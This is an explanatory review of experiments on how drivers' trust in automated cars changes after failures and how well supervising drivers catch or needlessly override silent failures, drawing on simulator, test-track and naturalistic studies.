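During the harmless malfunction in the Ulm experiment, the car gave a visual and audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 and was back at 5.74 after the next pass. The researchers used the longer questionnaire at this point too, and ratings also fell slightly, from 5.33 to 5.22, among drivers who had only experienced an ordinary pass. The malfunction itself therefore probably lowered trust by about half a point.

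Ebinger and colleagues tested a more frightening failure, in which the car twice swerved into the neighboring lane for about 20 seconds during a third drive. This happened near the beginning for half of the 40 drivers and near the end for the others. The researchers expected an early failure to reduce trust more, because people who have used a system for longer should understand it better and find a failure easier to explain. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. A drop of this size would take a driver's trust score from 5.5 to about 3.7.

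Among drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve had ended. It continued to rise for several ratings and recovered fully by the end of the drive. Drivers also watched the road more after the first failure and then returned to the video, without the gradual change seen in the trust ratings. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion has monitoring falling after a failure, but the measurements show that it rose.)

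Trust does not always recover. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 volunteers for a simulator experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, and analyzed data from 50 of them, aged 19 to 39. In training, the car kept a safety margin of seven seconds behind the vehicle ahead. In each of four short test drives, it cut this margin to 3.5 seconds after a few minutes, so it came too close when the vehicle ahead slowed down.

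The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. The share who thought automation safer than driving by hand fell from 58% to 24%. Participants were also less willing to let the car drive when they were tired, bored or in bad weather. Correa-Jullian and colleagues report significant changes in 10 of 12 statements, although they give an effect size of zero for two of these. No group had a fault-free car, so the simulator itself may have put some people off.

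The Los Angeles drivers had little chance to regain trust because the car failed on every drive, whereas the car at Ulm failed once and then drove well for several more passes. Drivers at Ulm also rated the car they were sitting in, while those in Los Angeles responded to statements about automated vehicles in general. It is sensible to distrust a car that tailgates on all four drives, but its failures are little evidence about other manufacturers' cars.

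### What advance information changes

The second Ulm experiment tested whether drivers lose less trust when they encounter a weakness they already know about. Its 47 participants, 27 years old on average, played Angry Birds and had to look up and touch the steering wheel each time a beep sounded, once a minute. The researchers told some of them that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. These drivers also received a detailed explanation of how the car would stop safely, and went through a malfunction in practice. The others learned only that the car would switch to a safe mode if something went wrong.

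| Group (11 to 13 drivers each) | Before | Just after | One pass later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, not informed | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, informed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, not informed | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, informed | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

Trust dipped by 0.47 points among the uninformed drivers and by 0.08 among the informed ones. The researchers conclude that information prevented the loss, because the dip was significant only in the uninformed group. They do not report a direct test of the difference between the two dips, which would be stronger evidence. With about a dozen people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

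Practice alone probably doesn't explain it, because everyone in the first experiment had experienced a malfunction in practice without being told why it happened, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when another one occurred. Being told the reason may therefore matter more than having experienced a malfunction before, although the two experiments tested different people.

Before the main drive, drivers who had been told about the weakness were not significantly more distrustful than uninformed drivers (averages of 5.19 and 5.33, respectively). This may be because the briefing said both that the sensors can fail and that the car then stops safely. Drivers told only that the sensors can fail might react differently.

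Körber, Baseler and Bengler found in *Introduction matters* (2018) that people's trust in the automation during the drive depended on how trustworthy they had been told it was. Trust ratings from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. The drivers at Ulm heard that safety came first, those in George's overtaking experiment heard that the car might cause collisions, and those in Ebinger and colleagues' experiment heard nothing about the automation's limitations.

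Information during the drive also matters. On two of the four drives in Los Angeles, drivers saw a warning to brake when their car got too close, and on the other two they had to notice the problem themselves. After each drive, they rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was.

| Average of the three ratings (1 to 7) | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
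|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The car had the same fault on every drive, so drivers gave it credit for recognizing the problem. That is reasonable, because a tailgating car is safer if it warns its driver. On average, heavy traffic lowered trust only when the car gave a warning, which contradicts Correa-Jullian and colleagues' suggestion that a warning partly makes up for the effect of heavy traffic. Perhaps drivers who got no warning already trusted the car so little that heavy traffic couldn't lower their trust further.

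The warning also changed the driver's role from supervising the car to responding to a takeover request. But drivers didn't know in advance whether they would get a warning, so the difference in trust reflects what the car did more than what drivers thought their job was.

### Does cooperation raise trust?

Direct comparisons have produced mixed results. Drivers in George's experiment reported more trust when they shared the steering than when control switched back and forth. In Brand's experiment, trust was the same whether drivers pressed one button or drove past the obstacle themselves. ELI's users rated the system significantly higher only for predictability.

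One possible explanation is that the driver's role affects trust mainly when the automation makes mistakes. In George's experiment, where the automation failed on every automated drive, trust depended on how easily drivers could correct the car. This had little effect in Brand's experiment, where the automation never did anything dangerous. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the controls, the traffic and what participants had heard beforehand.

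Asking for approval might also lower trust, just as a takeover request does. "Shall I pass the van?" shows the driver that the car can't decide alone. It could reduce trust less than "Take over", because the car still steers, or more if the question comes up at every parked van. Participants in the George, Brand and ELI studies rated their trust after a drive, when the effect of a single question may have worn off. Researchers could apply the Ulm method by measuring trust just before and just after each kind of request, and again once the automation has driven well for a while.

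### Is the trust deserved?

These experiments mostly show trust rising or falling, which is not enough to show that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the car's reliability. Suppose one car passes 99 out of 100 stopped vans safely and another passes 80. A driver who rates their trust in the first car as 6 and in the second as 5 has ranked them correctly. But nobody can tell whether 5 is too much trust for a car that fails one time in five, because the scale has no unit that corresponds to reliability.

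Researchers could ask drivers how many of the next 100 vans the car will pass safely, and compare the answers with its record. They could also check whether drivers look up where this car tends to fail and leave it alone elsewhere. This second check would also test reliance, and a driver who watches equally closely everywhere would fail it.

Ayoub and colleagues came closest to testing whether trust was calibrated. They varied the car's accuracy across three known levels, and participants' stated trust followed it. The participants' decisions were less well calibrated, because ten early videos continued to influence them.

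Other results are harder to reconcile with calibration. In the first Ulm experiment, drivers whose car had broken down on the main drive trusted it no less at the end than drivers whose car had not. That could be reasonable if they regarded a safe stop as a minor matter. The full recovery of trust after two long swerves into the next lane is harder to justify, because drivers couldn't see whether the fault had gone. They knew only that the car had twice left its lane within the past quarter of an hour and had since driven normally. Ebinger and colleagues nevertheless see the recovery as a sign of good calibration, because trust followed what the car could do at each moment.

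Greater trust can be a problem even if the automation works no worse than before, because how much drivers should trust it depends on their role. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* combines a survey with observations of everyday driving in Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to keep watching the road. As drivers gained experience, they became more willing to give up control and more comfortable not monitoring the automation closely. They also reported doing more things unrelated to driving, and the cars issued more warnings.

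## Can a supervising driver catch a failure that gives no warning?

Supervising drivers may miss a failure that gives no warning if they trust the car too much, or interfere when nothing is wrong if they trust it too little. On a Swedish test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit an object in their lane, most of them while looking at the road. Nearly all of them said they had expected the car to handle it. This result does not cover unnecessary interference, which is also a failure of oversight.

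### Four outcomes

When the automation approaches a stopped van, it either handles the situation properly or makes a mistake, and the driver either intervenes or doesn't.

| | Driver intervenes | Driver does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is wrong | Failure caught | Failure missed |
| Automation is right | Needless intervention | Correct non-intervention |

A driver catches a failure only by correcting it in time, so grabbing the wheel as the car hits a van counts as a miss.

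In an invented example, Anna and Ben each supervise a car through 100 encounters with stopped vans, and the car gets 10 of them wrong.

| Invented example | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 9 | 7 |
| Failures missed | 1 | 3 |
| Needless interventions | 27 | 3 |
| Correct non-interventions | 63 | 87 |

Anna misses two fewer failures than Ben but intervenes needlessly 24 more times. She is the better supervisor only if a missed failure does more than 12 times as much harm as a needless intervention. That is plausible if a missed failure causes a crash and a needless intervention causes a little extra braking, but less so if Anna's needless interventions include swerving into the next lane.

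Anna's extra interventions are harder to justify when failures are rarer. Suppose the car gets only 10 of 1,000 encounters wrong and each driver's rates stay the same. Anna now intervenes needlessly 297 times and Ben 33 times, so she makes 264 extra interventions to prevent the same two misses. A miss would have to be 132 times as harmful as a needless intervention to justify them. Anna would still rank first in an experiment where the car always fails, because she could never intervene needlessly.

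### Thirty minutes behind a lead car

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published three test-track experiments with 106 company employees, none of whom worked on driving automation. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analyzed the order of drivers' responses in the two experiments where the car did not brake for the obstacle.

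The car steered itself along a rural test road near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. The researchers told drivers to supervise throughout and said they could steer or brake at any time. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car.

Drivers could first see the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it. About three seconds later, the lead car blocked their view until it swerved, when they were about three seconds, or 60 meters, from the object.

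| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instructions | Short request to supervise | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | Half an hour of training, with videos of situations the car can't handle |
| Reminders | None | Look at the road | Look at the road; for half the drivers, also hold the wheel |
| Car's response to the object | Braked to a stop | None | None |
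| Drivers who hit the object | 0 | 5 | 16 |

Pipkorn and colleagues call this a Wizard-of-Oz study, which usually means that a hidden human drives in place of the automation. But according to Victor's group, software drove the car, while people in the back seat triggered the reminders and stood by in case of danger.

The reminders helped keep drivers' eyes on the road. In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once. One of them stared at the center of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another driver was asleep when the car reached the object. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for longer than eight seconds.

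Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments (28%) hit the object. All five who crashed in the second experiment had looked at the road throughout the last five seconds.

Holding the wheel didn't help noticeably either. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't. With groups this small, the data are still compatible with a hands-on requirement lowering the crash rate by up to 16 percentage points or raising it by up to 29. Resting a hand on a wheel that the car is turning also differs from haptic shared control.

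### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers saw the object but thought the car would brake or steer around it. One driver was about to steer but held back for this reason. According to a follow-up analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits.

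Trust ratings fit this account. Drivers rated afterwards how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation, and the average was 6.2 out of 7 among those who crashed and 3.8 among the others. Pipkorn and colleagues used these ratings to sort the drivers into 46 with high trust, 26 with low trust and four in between. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group.

The two groups also differed in when they acted. Pipkorn and colleagues used the videos to find when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer.

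| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hand on the wheel (if not already there) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Both groups seem to have noticed something at about the same time, but the trusting drivers waited longer to act. Of the drivers who crashed, only about two thirds had a hand on the wheel by impact, about half had started to steer, and none had braked.

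The main weakness is that drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who hit a garbage bag without braking may explain it by saying "I trusted the car", and someone who had to swerve may lower their rating because the car did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and late action as an association rather than proof that trust caused the delay. Of the 46 trusting drivers, 25 still avoided the object.

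### Or did they notice too late?

Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they hadn't noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although they had been looking at the road when the object came into view. If so, they would have had three seconds to react, which is little time for someone who has only been watching for half an hour.

Some of the eye data support this explanation too. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. Among the trusting drivers, those who crashed tended to look surprised later than those who avoided the object, but this difference did not pass the strict threshold Pipkorn and colleagues set.

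A comparison of the two objects in the third experiment suggests that late noticing was not the main cause of the collisions. Drivers showed surprise two seconds earlier for the inflatable car than for the garbage bag, presumably because the car was bigger. If late noticing were the main cause, fewer drivers should have hit the car, but 8 of 30 hit the car and 8 of 30 hit the bag.

The two explanations also overlap, because noticing an object is different from noticing a failure. A driver can see the mistake when a car pulls out in front of a truck, but can tell that a car has failed to brake only once the braking is overdue. The more confident drivers are that the car will brake, the longer they will wait for it.

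Drivers may judge this partly by looming, which is the growth of an object's image as they approach it. For small angles:

rate of growth = object's width × speed ÷ distance²

At 70 km/h, the image of a car 1.8 meters wide grows by about 0.6 degrees per second when the car is three seconds away, and by about 2.4 degrees per second when it is 1.5 seconds away. A driver who waits those 1.5 seconds sees the image growing four times as fast but has half as much time to react.

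Safe-D (2021), a US university research center on transportation safety, found that models based on looming, the apparent growth of the car ahead as it gets closer, matched drivers' responses to silent failures better than models based on ordinary reaction times. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who trust the automation tolerate more looming before they act. They cite a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), in which the car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control silently failed to respond. Drivers using adaptive cruise control braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

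Expectation therefore probably explains much of the delay, and inattention explains some of it. Part of the 28% may also be due to the test-track setting. Some drivers remarked that this was a controlled test and that hitting the object was probably harmless, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had chosen not to intervene. They might have intervened if the object had been a real car with people inside.

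### When leaving the car alone is right

Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, tested the opposite case, in which the car avoids the obstacle and the driver only has to let it. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, rode in a supposedly automated Ford that an experimenter was driving from the back seat. They knew the experimenter had a second set of controls, but the researchers told them these were for supporting the automation and stepping in if safety required it.

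After about two hours on public roads in Virginia, the participants moved to a test track. The car was in a Level 3 mode, in which the researchers had said drivers didn't need to watch the road. At 45 mph, the car ahead revealed a cardboard box in the lane. The participants' car began braking or swerving about 78 meters, or nearly four seconds, before the box. The maneuvers were firm but well short of an emergency stop.

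Of the 34 drivers with usable video, only two intervened. One steered around the box after the car had begun to brake, and the other switched the automation off partway through its swerve but followed much the same path. Another nine reached for the wheel or brake without taking control. In terms of the four outcomes, 32 drivers correctly did not intervene, and two intervened needlessly but harmlessly.

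Drivers in simulators have intervened more often than those in Virginia. Britten and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which 16% to 26% of drivers intervened while the car braked hard for a vehicle cutting in. In another, by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half intervened while the car brought itself to a safe state. Those maneuvers differed from the one in Virginia in purpose or severity, so the lower figure in Virginia doesn't mean drivers generally let the car carry out evasive maneuvers by itself.

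### What sitting still can mean

Britten and colleagues inferred from the lack of intervention that most participants trusted the system, but didn't ask them about trust. Twelve of the 34 drivers were looking away from the road when the maneuver began, so they may have had no opinion about it yet. Others may have relied on the person in the back seat or done what the briefing allowed.

Like the drivers who crashed at Gothenburg, most of those in Virginia left the driving to the car. The Gothenburg drivers missed a failure, but the Virginia drivers were right, because their car did not keep going toward the box. Nobody knows how many of the 32 in Virginia would have stepped in if it had.

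Victor's first experiment recorded the same outcome for drivers in very different states. The car braked by itself, and 24 of the 30 drivers left it alone. One was the driver who was asleep, whose result counts as a correct non-intervention. Ten others had felt an impulse to brake or steer but hadn't acted on it. Most of the rest said they had trusted the car.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know where drivers were looking, whether they had prepared to act and what they expected the car to do. They also need to observe the same drivers both when the car is right and when it is wrong. Otherwise, a driver who never intervenes will look like an excellent supervisor in an experiment like Virginia's and a terrible one in an experiment like Gothenburg's.

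### Failures that drivers can see coming

Drivers can sometimes predict a failure from the road even when the car gives no warning. In *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto, Hopkins (2019) compared these failures with ones that drivers could not foresee. The 36 participants, aged 25 to 30, had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. In a simulator, they followed a car at 50 mph with both systems on and could do a word-matching task on a tablet.

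The predictable failure happened at an intersection, where the car followed the road's edge line into a right-turn lane instead of going straight. Drivers had learned in training that lane keeping might do this. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered off a straight road for no visible reason.

Everyone drove both scenarios without a warning display and again with one. For 19 drivers, the display was a takeover request, which showed a picture of hands on a wheel and gave a loud beep six seconds before the failure. The other 17 had a reliability display, which used a scale of seven bars to show continuously how well the automation could cope. It dropped to five bars 26 seconds before the failure, four bars at 20 seconds and three at 14. Six seconds before the failure, it fell below a marked threshold, turned orange and gave the same beep.

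| Drivers who took over before the failure | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request, predictable failure | 5% | 37% |
| Takeover request, unpredictable failure | 0% | 41% |
| Reliability display, predictable failure | 18% | 94% |
| Reliability display, unpredictable failure | 0% | 82% |

In the drives without a display, the car gave no warning before it failed. Drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner when the failure was predictable, and they used the tablet about a third less in the half minute before it. But they didn't take over significantly sooner. Hopkins suggests that they waited to see what the car would do, since neither failure threatened a crash. Nobody took over before the car veered off the straight road, and it then spent an average of two seconds or more outside its lane.

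DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2020), in *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation*, did find a difference in takeover time. The 18 drivers they analyzed, apparently from the takeover-request group of the same experiment, took over 0.51 seconds sooner at the predictable failure than at the unpredictable one. They had also spent more of the time before the predictable failure looking at the road. In the webinar *Automated Vehicles*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2020) added that takeover requests made drivers look at the road more only when the failure was unpredictable. Drivers were probably already watching the road at the intersection, where the failure was predictable.

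### What the reliability display adds

The reliability display brought takeovers forward by about two seconds more than the takeover request did. Hopkins warns that the comparison isn't fair, because the displayed reliability started falling 20 seconds before the takeover request appeared. Drivers may have acted sooner because they had more notice, and a takeover request given 26 seconds ahead might have worked just as well. The two displays did not differ significantly in how much they raised trust.

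A failure also followed every drop in the display's reading, so taking over early was always right. A real display would sometimes drop in fog or on worn lane markings and then recover without any failure. Drivers who took over at every drop would resemble Anna, while those who learned to ignore small drops might miss one that preceded a failure. Hopkins recommends testing a display that both rises and falls, which would show how often drivers take over needlessly.

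A more basic problem is that a car able to warn of its failure 26 seconds ahead isn't failing silently. A car probably couldn't foresee a sudden software error, and DeGuzman and Donmez acknowledge that a takeover request may not always be possible. A reliability display could even make a silent failure harder to catch, because it would show seven full bars, indicating that the automation was working well.

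### Only the first failure is a surprise

Drivers tend to respond especially badly the first time a reliable system fails, which researchers call the first-failure effect. An experiment can measure this effect only if drivers first get used to a system that works. The Toronto drivers did not get this chance, because they experienced both kinds of failure in a practice drive and two more failures in each six-minute drive afterwards. The drivers in George's overtaking experiment did not get it either. People in these experiments were expecting something to go wrong, so the results show how well an alert driver can correct a failure more than how likely an ordinary driver is to notice one.

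Repetition can also make drivers less careful, as the 12 safe approvals before Walch's surprise trial may have done. Even experiencing a failure may not make them more careful. In Victor's second experiment, the car slowly drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag. In the third experiment, which had no drift, 8 of 30 drivers hit the bag, so the earlier failure had no obvious benefit. But if drivers did nothing, the car eventually steered back, so they may have learned that it corrects its own mistakes.

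Forewarning also had little effect. The drivers in the third experiment had learned in training that the car would not detect some obstacles, and 27% of them crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read the manual. Victor and colleagues suspect that half an hour of flawless driving outweighed what drivers had heard in the classroom, sometimes up to two weeks earlier. The experiments also differed in their reminders and objects, and neither had an untrained group facing the same obstacle, so the training may have prevented some crashes that this comparison can't show.

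It takes many drivers to measure precisely how people respond to a first surprise. Even with 76 drivers, the 28% crash rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%. Testing each driver ten times would narrow the interval, but most of those tests would involve drivers who had already been surprised.

Needless interventions are easier to measure because they occur in common situations. Researchers could have the car pass ten stopped vans correctly during a long drive and then fail at the eleventh. With 100 drivers, they would observe 1,000 chances to intervene needlessly and 100 first failures. The ten correct passes would also lead drivers to expect the car to cope, as an owner would after similar experience.

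## Do the findings hold on real roads?

Most of the experiments took place in simulators, where participants face no physical danger and few spend more than an hour or two. Studies in real cars support some of the simulator results, including how quickly a driver who is watching the road can respond to a takeover request. But many of these studies involve trained test drivers, driving examiners or enthusiasts, and very few directly compare takeovers with cooperative control.

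### What each setting controls and what it loses

| Setting | What researchers control | Danger to the driver | Motion | Exposure | Activity during automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Traffic, hazards and requests | None | None or partial | Usually one visit | Usually assigned |
| Test track | Hazards and requests | Small | Real | Usually one visit | Limited by the instructions |
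| Wizard-of-Oz car on public roads | Requests and the car's behavior, but not traffic | Real, but a hidden driver is in control | Real | One or a few drives | Limited by the instructions |
| Naturalistic recording | Almost nothing | Real | Real | Weeks to years | The driver's own choice |

A simulator is the easiest place to compare roles, because every driver can meet the same truck at the same moment. But drivers who know that a crash can't hurt them may take more risks, and a static simulator doesn't reproduce the forces they would feel when a car brakes or swerves. Test tracks provide those forces but not ordinary traffic, and some of the Gothenburg drivers had guessed that the obstacle was harmless. In naturalistic recording, people drive their own cars on ordinary trips, so researchers have to work out afterwards why a driver intervened.

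Boredom is particularly hard to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers usually stage a hazard every few minutes to collect enough data, but the owner of an automated car may drive for months without meeting one. Participants also tend to do the task they are given, while owners choose whether to text, daydream or watch the road.

Simulators may also make takeovers look slower than they are. In a 2017 comparison by Eriksson and colleagues, drivers took 3.08 seconds to take over in a Tesla Model S and 4.56 seconds in a simulator, according to a table in Favarò, Eurich and colleagues (2019), *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*. Both times were measured to the end of the driver's response, so they are longer than takeover times measured to the first input.

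A simulator error does little harm to a comparison of roles if it is the same for every role. For example, if simulators add 1.5 seconds to every takeover, the faster condition is still faster. An error that affects only one role is a greater worry. Fear of a real crash might make drivers check the oncoming lane before approving a maneuver but hardly change how fast they grab the wheel. To find out, researchers would have to test both roles in simulators and on real roads.

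### Why test drivers take over so quickly

Companies that test automated cars in California have to report each time the automation disengages. The early annual reports also had to include how long the driver took to resume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analyzed the California data from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues report in their review that this analysis covers 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, with mean takeover times from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' collection of mostly simulator studies.

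Liang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. Differences between the drivers probably explain more of the gap than the setting does. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, report that the companies' test drivers were formally trained, stayed constantly alert and were told to take control as often as they felt necessary. They were doing a Level 2 driver's job, regardless of what the car could do. Simulator volunteers, by contrast, often have to put down a game and work out what is happening.

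Frequent practice on the road doesn't seem to be the main reason drivers took over quickly in the Californian tests. Mercedes-Benz reported almost one disengagement per mile and Google about one per thousand miles, but their drivers took over in nearly the same time after system failures, averaging 0.84 and 0.83 seconds. Drivers at both companies were watching the road. In Gallouin's simulator experiment, drivers who were watching the road when the request came responded in 1.01 seconds, close to the Californian average.

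The measurements also differ, because California timed drivers from the alert until they "assumed manual control", which need not mean a deliberate steering or braking input. Some companies reported only that their drivers had taken less than a second, which was too vague for Dixit and colleagues to include. Of the 652 system failures they analyzed, 639 happened on streets, while many simulator experiments use motorways.

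These times also exclude most disengagements, because there is no takeover time to record when a driver steps in without an alert. Drivers initiated an average of 86% of disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports, sometimes just out of caution, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024).

Google simulated 69 of its driver-initiated disengagements and found that 13 would have ended in a collision without the driver's intervention. This shows that attentive, trained people can catch dangerous errors, but not how many they miss. It also doesn't show how often they intervene needlessly, because Google counted only cases in which safety required the driver to take over.

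### Volunteers in a real automated car

iMOVE's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving safety study*, an Australian project also called CHAD, tested ordinary drivers. Its 73 participants, 47 years old on average, each sat in the driver's seat of ZOE2, a Level 4 research prototype, for 30 minutes on a test track. The researchers randomly assigned 37 of them to a drive with a high likelihood of takeovers and 36 to one with a low likelihood.

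That design could show whether drivers respond faster when they expect to be needed, but the published summary doesn't give separate takeover times for the two groups. It recommends allowing at least five to six seconds for a takeover, which would be enough for most drivers even at their slowest.

The recommendation applies only if drivers are not allowed to do anything else during automation. The researchers encouraged participants to read or use their phones, but camera footage showed that most did not. Many experiments avoid this problem by assigning a task, so they may overstate how distracted people would be on their first ride. Early results from follow-up tests with assigned cognitive tasks suggested that takeovers took about two seconds longer on average.

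Although their behavior gave a different impression, the participants rated themselves after the drive as less stressed about automated driving and more comfortable with the idea of doing something else during it. This could mean that people start to do other things only after several drives, just as the commuters in Nottingham looked at the road less by the end of the week.

iMOVE also reports that steering was less stable in the first five seconds after a takeover. On average, the car stayed within 1.75 meters of its planned path, which the summary describes as within the width of a standard 3.5-meter lane. But cars have width too. If a car 1.8 meters wide is following the middle of such a lane, its wheels reach the line after a deviation of only 0.85 meters:

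room on each side = (3.5 m − 1.8 m) ÷ 2 = 0.85 m

A car 1.75 meters off its path would be halfway into the next lane, so the figure doesn't show that drivers stayed in theirs.

### Eight examiners in traffic jams

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied Level 3 driving in real traffic in their 2025 paper *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Their participants were eight professional assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, who train experienced drivers to become examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing a live view of the road. A professional driver in front drove the car and imitated a system that handles traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

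During drives that averaged 73 minutes, the assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. They also took over 43 times without a request, or about once every 13 minutes. Often the car had left a gap large enough for others to cut in, or was driving more slowly than the traffic around it. Some of these interventions may not have been needed for safety, but they served other purposes, such as keeping up with traffic or letting someone merge.

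Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that the assessors treated a Level 3 system as if it were Level 2. With a few exceptions, such as one who briefly checked his phone, the assessors kept watching the traffic. The researchers question whether drivers can ever disengage as fully as Level 3 allows in theory.

The instructions suggest a simpler explanation. The researchers told participants that their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever they felt it necessary, which is a Level 2 role. They also asked them to describe their thoughts aloud, which makes it harder to stop paying attention. The participants were also professionals whose job is to notice what could go wrong.

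The number of unprompted takeovers also depended on the experimenter. One experimenter issued non-urgent requests relatively often. The other three more often let a situation develop, for instance until the gap ahead was very large, and their participants took over more often without being asked. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often drivers of a real Level 3 car would intervene.

When asked to take over, the assessors usually pressed the takeover buttons at once and looked for the reason during or after the takeover. One agreed that this had been a startle reaction. This supports the simulator finding that a short takeover time doesn't show that the driver has understood the situation. But the assessors weren't really driving after they pressed the buttons, so the study can't show whether acting before they knew the reason made their driving worse.

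### Takeovers that nobody requested

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, analyzed drivers of Level 2 cars on ordinary trips. Their dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data from ten seconds before each takeover to ten seconds after. The recordings come from openpilot, an add-on system that can either drive the car or record while the factory system drives. People who install it and share their recordings are probably more interested in driving automation than most owners.

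The researchers set aside takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver started to act before the automation switched off. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the median lead was only 0.08 seconds and pressing the brake often switches the automation off.

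The seconds after the automation switched off are more important for safety. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

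A driver can brake correctly and still see the time to collision fall for a while. It starts to rise only when the driver slows the car, relative to the one ahead, by more than a certain amount:

required relative deceleration = closing speed² ÷ gap

Suppose a car is 40 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second, so the time to collision is four seconds. To stop that time from falling, the driver must brake at 10² ÷ 40 = 2.5 m/s². If the driver takes one second to reach that deceleration, the time to collision drops to about 3.5 seconds. A collision-avoidance system that stopped intervening as soon as the driver touched the brake would withdraw its help while the danger was still growing.

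However, the 78.5% figure doesn't show that handing over control made matters worse. Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the gap was already closing, and the time to collision might have fallen further if the automation had stayed on. Across all 3,827 cases with usable measurements before and after, the proportion was 62.5%.

They also tested whether drivers step in when the car brakes later than a person would. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to estimate how a human would have driven the previous second of the automated approach. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead was looming (growing in their view) faster than this estimate. Each extra 0.01 per second of looming raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. This is consistent with the test-track evidence that drivers judge a silent failure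 partly by how fast the obstacle looms. But including the extra looming improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

The recordings show the road but not the driver's eyes, so they can't show whether a driver who braked late had been looking at a phone or had trusted the car to brake. Every clip in the dataset contains a takeover, so the dataset can't show how often drivers miss failures.

### What owners believe about shared steering

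Some cars on the road already share the steering with their drivers. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of 1,260 US owners who used Level 2 systems. At the time, lane centering in the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, as in haptic shared control. In the Tesla and General Motors systems, it switched off when the driver did this, as in traded control.

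Owners watched videos filmed from a car with their own brand's system and said what they would do. In the most hazardous video, the car was about to pass a pickup truck whose trailer had been swerving in and out of its lane.

| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan/Infiniti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centering when the driver steers | Switches off | Switches off | Stays on | Stays on |
| Hands-free driving on some roads | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
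| Thought they could drive hands-free for 30 s or longer | 45% | 34% | 47% | 38% |
| Said they never drove hands-free | 19% | 25% | 22% | 33% |
| Would steer to one side of the lane when passing the trailer | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel when passing it | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

Most owners of each of the four brands believed that their lane centering stayed on while they steered, which was not true of Tesla's and GM's systems. A Tesla owner who steers around a pothole and expects the car to keep centering itself could drift out of the lane. Many owners were also wrong about whether their system allowed hands-free driving.

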